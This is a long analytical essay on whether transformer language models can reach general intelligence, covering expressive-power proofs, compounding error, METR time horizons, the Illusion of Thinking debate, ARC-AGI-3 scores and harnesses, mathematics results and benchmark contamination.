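### What a transformer can compute in a single pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises all the lists together in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from the other tokens most relevant to it. One pass through all the layers produces one new token.

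A language model has the same number of layers whether its input is a sentence or a book. It can do many computations in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps one after another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that make this limit precise. Researchers show that a circuit can imitate each layer using only simple parts that compute "and", "or", "not" and "most of these inputs are 1". Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has a fixed depth, however long the input. Computer scientists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

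Some tasks seem to need more consecutive steps as they get bigger. One example is working out from a list of roads between pairs of towns whether any route leads from one town to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses this problem, with points and links in place of towns and roads, as one that a transformer probably can't solve in a single pass for maps of every size. This limit is only probable because nobody has proved that fixed-depth circuits are weaker than ordinary computers, although most researchers believe they are.

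A stricter limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed number of digits, a single pass can't determine whether a string of zeros and ones is mostly ones, at least not for strings of every length.

### How written steps enlarge the class

Models now usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the road example, a model can write down the towns it has reached, read them back on the next pass, and add the neighbouring towns. Each token it writes allows another full pass, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the problem.

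Researchers have proved that with enough written steps, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it writes down each move and each symbol. To read the current cell, it adds up all the past moves to get its position, then looks up the symbol it last wrote there.

The table gives the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect for an input of n tokens. Some of the proofs use a simplified form of attention, and all of the results allow numerical precision to grow slowly with n.

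| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve |
| About log n (10 for 1,000 tokens) | Still only those problems |
| About n | Everything a computer can do in about n steps, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a fixed power of n steps |
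| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can |

The limit on a single pass is real but doesn't apply to models that write at length. Anyone who still argues from representation has to show that some human ability is beyond all computers or would take too many written steps. A task that required a trillion tokens would take a model that writes 100 tokens a second more than 300 years.

The proofs don't show that training will teach a model to use its written steps well, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) say of their own results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. That has to be tested experimentally, and so far the gains are large. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with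 670 billion parameters, failed on lists of more than six words. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

A fixed-depth circuit can add many numbers at once, so DeepSeek-V3's failure doesn't directly confirm the theorems. They don't rule out the task it failed at, so its training must have fallen well short of what its design permits.

### LeCun's argument from compounding error

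A language model feeds each token it produces back into its input, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. In March 2023 LeCun made this the basis of an argument on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each step goes wrong with probability e, the probability that all n steps are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of success is about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000. Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, with each step independent of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

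If the model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per step, and the chance of success after 10,000 steps rises from 0.005% to about 90%. After a million steps, however, it is back to 0.005%. Correcting a fixed share of errors therefore lets the model complete tasks a hundred times longer, but there is still a limit. To keep succeeding on ever longer tasks, a model must also get better at checking its work, or use outside checks such as running a program to see whether it works.

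The assumption of a constant error rate can also be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, adding the number assigned to one word in each turn. Nearly all of them got the first turn right, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because the models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the conversation. The researchers confirmed this by planting wrong answers in the history, and the effect also appeared in larger models.

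For Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made these models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models ignored their earlier answers. In either case, earlier errors led to later ones because of how some language models were trained and used, and this does not happen in every model that writes one token at a time.

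### A test of the constant error rate

LeCun's formula predicts how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides relevant measurements. METR is a research organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks and times human experts on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

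Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked out what these horizons should look like if an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then fall like the radioactivity of a sample, halving with each further stretch of length T₅₀, the 50% horizon. For a task of length t,

success rate = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

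T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published its first study in 2025, it was about a quarter (15 minutes compared with 59). Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in 2026, fits a constant failure rate less well. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Blockchain News gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the 80% horizon is at most 0.19 times the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of more than 5 hours.

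A ratio below 0.32 means that failures are concentrated early in tasks, so that an agent which has survived for a while becomes less likely to fail in the next minute. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton analysed METR's data with a more flexible formula:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k close to 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

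| k | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (most AI agents) | 0.15 | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 20% |

This counts against LeCun's assumption and suggests that agents do better on long tasks than it predicts. But it doesn't prove that agents correct their mistakes, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had already pointed out. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15.

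METR's method also limits what anyone can conclude from its time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to each model's successes and failures plotted against the logarithm of task length, then reads the horizons off the curve. The curve can't exactly match the shape implied by a constant failure rate, and results on very long tasks can shift its estimates for much shorter ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours.

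The data also include few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the 50% horizon fell by 20% and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, which is almost the whole difference under dispute. Hamilton's formula and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

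A better test would take one kind of task, make it longer in stages, and record every mistake and repair. If the rate of unrepaired mistakes stayed the same across generations of models, LeCun's argument would be strong. GPT-5's 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy imply an average error rate of only about one in 10,000 per step on that very simple task.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experimental case against reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small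 boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity, and suggested that current approaches may be facing fundamental barriers.

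Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers approach the limit on a model's output, and that models sometimes cut their answers short to avoid writing out thousands of moves. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he says he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

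Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and their main results held. Models failed on 8 disks, even though the 255 moves required fit easily within the output limit. They typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves, which stopping early to save space doesn't explain. Lawsen's programs aren't decisive either, because the puzzle's solution is in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it.

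Compounding error explains much of the collapse on this puzzle. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, it roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with 8 disks. Squaring that gives about 3% for 9 disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report that its performance collapsed, so the collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues similarly interpret the result as a failure to carry out a plan that the models already knew. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help.

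Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one form of this explanation by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. But this removes only the randomness in the model's choices, and the most probable token can also be wrong.

The River Crossing failures are harder to explain away. The puzzle takes only 11 moves with three pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, failed after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger crossings. If so, the model depended heavily on having seen similar solutions, which is a more serious weakness than losing track in a long list. The tested models all date from early 2025, though. New puzzles with short solutions would show whether later models share the weakness, particularly if the testers also invented the rules.

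### World models

LeCun also argues that training on text doesn't give a machine a world model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the related claim in 2018 that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, meaning what would happen if someone changed something. Guerzhoy classifies both arguments as claims about learning.

One early prediction of this kind failed quickly. In 2020 Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" correctly and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy thinks either that greater scale let GPT-3 learn the pattern without a world model, or that models can learn something like a world model from text.

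Researchers have since looked inside networks for more direct evidence. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match. So a model can learn to represent at least a simple world from sequences of symbols, and use that representation to make predictions.

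Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good world model. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for little besides predicting orbits.

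Both experiments used small networks trained for one purpose, so neither settles what the largest models have learned. The premise about text also applies to fewer and fewer systems. Bender and Koller allowed that a model trained on images, or on computer code together with its results, might learn meaning, and companies now train leading models on both. A critic could still predict that these models will fail to work out the consequences when one fact about a familiar situation changes, such as when a street is closed or a rule is reversed.

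### Learning from less data

By age 13, a child has heard or read very roughly 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. Critics conclude that language models learn in a fundamentally worse way than children do and will never master work that leaves few written records.

The comparison leaves out what a child inherits from evolution and learns from sight, touch and experiment. Developers also train a model only once and can then run millions of copies, so training can be practical even if it is too inefficient for any single person. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no change to its parameters. For most jobs, an adult's learning should be compared with this kind of learning rather than with training, because an adult starts a new job already knowing a great deal.

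The inefficiency is more serious under some definitions of AGI than others. Under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, it would come close to disqualifying language models. If AGI only has to do most cognitive tasks as well as people, the inefficiency matters only where data are scarce. Researchers could measure the gap by inventing a language or a trade, teaching it to people and models with the same lessons, and comparing how many each needs. If models still needed thousands of times as many lessons as people after several more generations of models, that would be good evidence that scaling alone won't close the gap.

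### Learning after training

Vinyals named learning from experience as one thing today's models still lack. LeCun, quoted in The Decoder, makes a similar point when he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model loses what it works out for a user unless someone saves it as text. Developers could keep training the model on new experience, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

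Language models usually rely on saved text instead of learning through practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a model that can take in 256,000 tokens at once, or about 190,000 words. A worker who read and wrote 20,000 words a day would fill that in two working weeks. After that, the model has to rely on summaries and on searching its old notes. This may be enough for facts such as a client's preferences, but it is less clear that notes can replace practice, since most people would learn little about playing the violin from a diary of their own lessons.

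A language model with fixed parameters could still learn in principle. When a computer learns something, its memory changes but its processor stays the same. A transformer that can write unlimited intermediate steps can run any program, so it could run a learning program and store the results in the text it writes. Whether training can produce a model that does this well is unknown.

A long job would test whether notes can substitute for learning. A company could give an AI system and a new employee the same unfamiliar work for six months, without letting the developers retrain the system, and count their mistakes each week. The system might make fewer mistakes at first. If the employee kept improving while the system made the same errors in the last month as in the first, notes would have failed as a substitute.

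## How AI systems do on problems unlike their training data

Six-month trials in a real job would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on shorter tests. The most useful ones give a system problems unlike anything in its training data, because people who disagree about AGI expect different results. Those who think language models can only recombine what they have read expect them to keep failing, while those who think AGI is hard but feasible expect them to fail at first and then improve.

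Suppose the first person gives a 5% chance that a model will do well on such a test within a year, and the second gives 30%. Success would multiply the odds in favour of the open route by six, while failure would multiply the odds against it by only about 1.4, because the second person also thought failure was likely.

To test how a model handles unfamiliar problems, the problems must differ from its training data in more than their details. Probably nobody has ever asked a model to multiply a given pair of twenty-digit numbers, but a model that knows the method isn't facing a new kind of problem. Testers also need to know how people do under similar conditions, since a score of 40% could be far below or far above what people achieve. We learn most from a test when someone has predicted the result, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

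### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in the largest hollow shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas about objects and shapes. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 version whose puzzles combine several rules.

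The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of scores on the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 did much better that December. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%, but by March 2026 the leading companies' systems had effectively saturated both tests, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A test is saturated when the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong systems.

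Some of this progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. Those are the right colours, but the prompt didn't give the colour code, so the model's training data presumably included many ARC puzzles. A developer can also use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the correct solutions. The hidden test puzzles then differ from the ones used in training only in their details.

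ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games hidden and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

To find out how people do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

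The scoring rewards efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, it scores

(h / a)²

for that level, up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, an AI that finishes only the first level at human speed scores 1/15, or about 7%.

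The table gives scores on the hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Date | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

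### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only what it writes in its visible replies and loses its private reasoning after every move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material when the record gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

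OpenAI had already complained about the older set-up in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh on every turn and could no longer see its earliest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score is from the hidden games, which are harder.

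Chollet replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. This distinction matters because such software can greatly raise a model's score without making the model more general. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness, and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

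The higher score is easy to misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting really produces no private reasoning, the result must be due to compaction or some other difference between the harnesses, not retained reasoning.

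The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because it is the same for every model. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also succeed under the Standard conditions, where it has to decide what to write down. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% is right, Astra probably beat the average tester even under those conditions, since the hidden games are harder for people too.

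A score of 62.7% is also hard to interpret on its own. A nearly human-level AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would get about that score. So would an AI that played as efficiently as people but usually failed the last of five levels, the hardest part of each game.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need to explore far more than people even when they won. It now says that this holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

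Astra was much more expensive than a person. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

Practice might explain part of Astra's result, as with the earlier tests. OpenAI could have trained Astra on games resembling the public ones, and the 55 hidden games in this set pass through companies' servers whenever the foundation tests a model. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. The foundation has another 55 games that it guards more closely, and a high score on those would be better evidence that Astra can handle new games.

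### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules, one way to win, and no randomness, and most take people only a few minutes. Real work often has no clear goal, and its rules change while someone is doing it.

The tests' shared design also makes failure more informative than success. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A system that fails at something most people find easy is not yet as general as they are. Passing shows only that the system has closed one gap between AI and people, which the designers chose because it was open at the time. Once systems close that gap, the designers look for another and build the next test around it.

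When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so critics would be wrong to say it changed the standard after seeing the result. The time taken to close each gap is also evidence. The best systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about one year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. If designers ever find it hard to think of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, that will be stronger evidence than any single score.

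### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath between those dates, after finding errors in 42% of its problems.

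The problems were newly written, but OpenAI may have already seen them, because it paid for the original benchmark and had access to almost all of its questions. That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but it makes the result weaker evidence than a result on a test that no developer could see. The answers are also short enough for software to check, so a model can get credit for a correct answer without a valid proof.

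Testing AI systems on unsolved problems avoids the danger of leaked answers, but people hear about the successes and not the failures. A team led by the mathematician Tony Feng, working with Google DeepMind, addressed this in January 2026 by running a Gemini-based system on 700 questions of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The system settled 13 of them. Five of its solutions appeared to be new, and it found previously published answers to the other eight. The team suspected that many of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The rate of apparently new solutions, below 1%, is modest but well above zero, and later models are much stronger.

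In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each. AGI Society reports that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise it (rewrite it so that a program can check every step) and verify it. As of 10 September, the proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny.

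A formal check makes a gap in the reasoning unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the proof holds, it can't be a memorised solution, and it would show that an AI system can solve at least one problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

Ability in mathematics doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. The same model scored 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games under the Standard conditions. On the public games, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average person, even with the company's preferred settings.

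### Longer tasks and open-ended research

METR's time horizons track progress over a longer period than the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. That is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or a doubling at least every four and a half months. In January, METR estimated a faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

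The corrections to METR's method barely affect this trend, since a 20% error is only about a third of a doubling. The type of task is a more important limitation. Because a program can grade most of METR's software tasks, companies can train models on as many similar tasks as they want. METR's measurements therefore show that models are completing longer tasks in a familiar field, not that they can handle an unfamiliar one. The tasks are also tidy and self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find out what a colleague wants.

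*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this difference is fundamental. It says reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and their answers can be reliably checked. People can reason about subjects they know little about, so the foundation considered the models' dependence on knowledge a key reason they fell short of AGI. Astra's results on unfamiliar games have weakened this argument since the foundation made it in the spring of 2026. But those games still meet the second condition, because a system finds out for certain whether it has completed a level.

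Research often provides no such signal. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

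Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and NeurIPS also rejects most papers that people submit. The judges had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them unusually well informed or unusually hard to please. The study is most useful for showing where the agents fell short. They could build and run experiments, so their weakness was in choosing experiments or interpreting the results. That is consistent with the foundation's view that models do best where something can check their work.

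### When scores mislead

Landgrebe and Smith's main example of a misleading benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

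Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but faulty tests make it look worse. The flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). If correct solutions failed on all of them, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the solutions would score about 84%. A model that scored 95% might then have remembered the particular solutions that the faulty tests accept.

SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks and better protection against leaks, should show how much memorisation affects scores. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking but concede that part of the gap reflects the harder tasks. The two scores alone don't show how large that part is. Launch scores are also a poor guide to what models can do a year later, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

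Memorisation affects other kinds of test too. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess the missing text. A model that only knew the subject could rarely do that, so these models had probably seen the questions in training. A review of 55 studies found that no method for detecting whether a model has seen test questions in training works reliably in all cases. Some companies also reported results selectively on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

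Landgrebe and Smith conclude that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contain much of the material that testers use to score them. This goes further than their evidence. Elsewhere in the essay, they say that not every high score is contaminated, but that testers can rarely rule contamination out. That is a reason to give most scores less weight and to look more closely at the few that memorisation can't explain.

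Proofs of open problems, once mathematicians have checked them, are the safest evidence of how AI systems do on new problems. ARC-AGI-3 comes next, because its games were hidden and designed to differ from the public ones, and ARC Prize ran the tests itself. METR's trend is too steep for leaked answers alone to explain easily, but it covers a narrow range of work. FrontierMath is weaker evidence because OpenAI had access to the questions. High scores on SWE-bench Verified and popular multiple-choice tests show very little about how systems do on new problems.

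### The claim that AGI had arrived

Since Huang and Brockman hadn't named a test for their claim, AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain.

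Other proposed tests involve physical tasks or jobs. In the Coffee Test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. A system that failed the Coffee Test could still count as AGI if the term covers only cognitive tasks, but the employment test is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

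Astra's results on work-related tests are mixed. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra is therefore unreliable at some office tasks, but the scores alone don't show whether people would do better. OpenAI's GDPval test compares a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves open whether Astra meets the company's definition of AGI.

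The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had agreed on them in 2024 for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. Both men would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The table lists the tasks alongside the results described so far.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
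|---|---|
| Learn a new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Strong, from Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Turn any published proof into a form that software can check | Partial: OpenAI says Astra formalised one major proof |
| Make a Nobel-level discovery with little human help | Claimed for Navier–Stokes, but by a different model |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Doubtful: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work |
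| Follow the plot and characters of a new film | None of these results applies |
| Do the same for a new novel | None of these results applies |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | None of these results applies |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | None of these results applies |
| Write a Pulitzer-level book with little human help | None of these results applies |
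| Write an Oscar-level screenplay with little human help | None of these results applies |

Only the video-game task looks close to a pass. GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after its training data ended, although the first *Slay the Spire* was well known. For most of the other tasks, no result here clearly shows whether Astra would pass or fail.

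To pass, a system must complete at least eight of the ten tasks, so it would have to manage at least one of the prize-winning book, the screenplay and the Nobel-level discovery. Very few people could do any of these. That standard is reasonable if AGI means matching the best people in every field, but a machine as capable as an ordinary adult would fall well short of it.

AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. If one model proves a theorem and another wins at games, neither has shown that it can do both. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore weaker evidence that Astra itself is an AGI, though it may still be evidence that OpenAI can build something more general.

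OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that it is more intelligent than its predecessor but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". This is one experienced user's impression, but Epoch AI's November work trial, in which GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short, supports it.

### How the predictions fared

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on hidden and changing problems, and Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with any plain reading of that prediction. Their underlying theory is less affected, because they accept that computers can handle systems with fixed rules, and each ARC-AGI-3 game is a short program. They could say, without contradicting themselves, that Astra has mastered 55 simple systems and still can't cope with a complex one. A fairer test of the theory would be a job that involves other people and changes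 unpredictably.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to show that AI systems are poor copies of the human mind. ARC-AGI-3 barely tests this prediction, because it measures success and efficiency rather than resemblance to the human mind. Astra tends to finish levels in half as many actions as people do, which could even count as a difference from human behaviour. The uneven performance of models like GPT-5.6 Sol fits van Rooij and colleagues' view better, though an unfinished technology would probably perform unevenly too.

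LeCun's claims about language models have had a mixed record. In one game, Astra was still correctly recording its position and the direction it was facing after about 700 frames, so small errors had not compounded and ruined the run in the way he suggests they would. It also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them in a compact notation of its own, which looks a lot like building a world model. But the worlds were tiny, and developers had trained Astra on far more than plain text. LeCun could say that he was objecting to an earlier kind of system.

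Chollet and his colleagues predicted that models trained only to predict text would do poorly on new puzzles however large they became. In March 2026 such models still scored badly even on ARC-AGI-1. Progress came once models could reason at length before answering. Chollet and his colleagues also predicted that people would remain much more efficient than AI in unfamiliar games, but this was proved wrong within six months.

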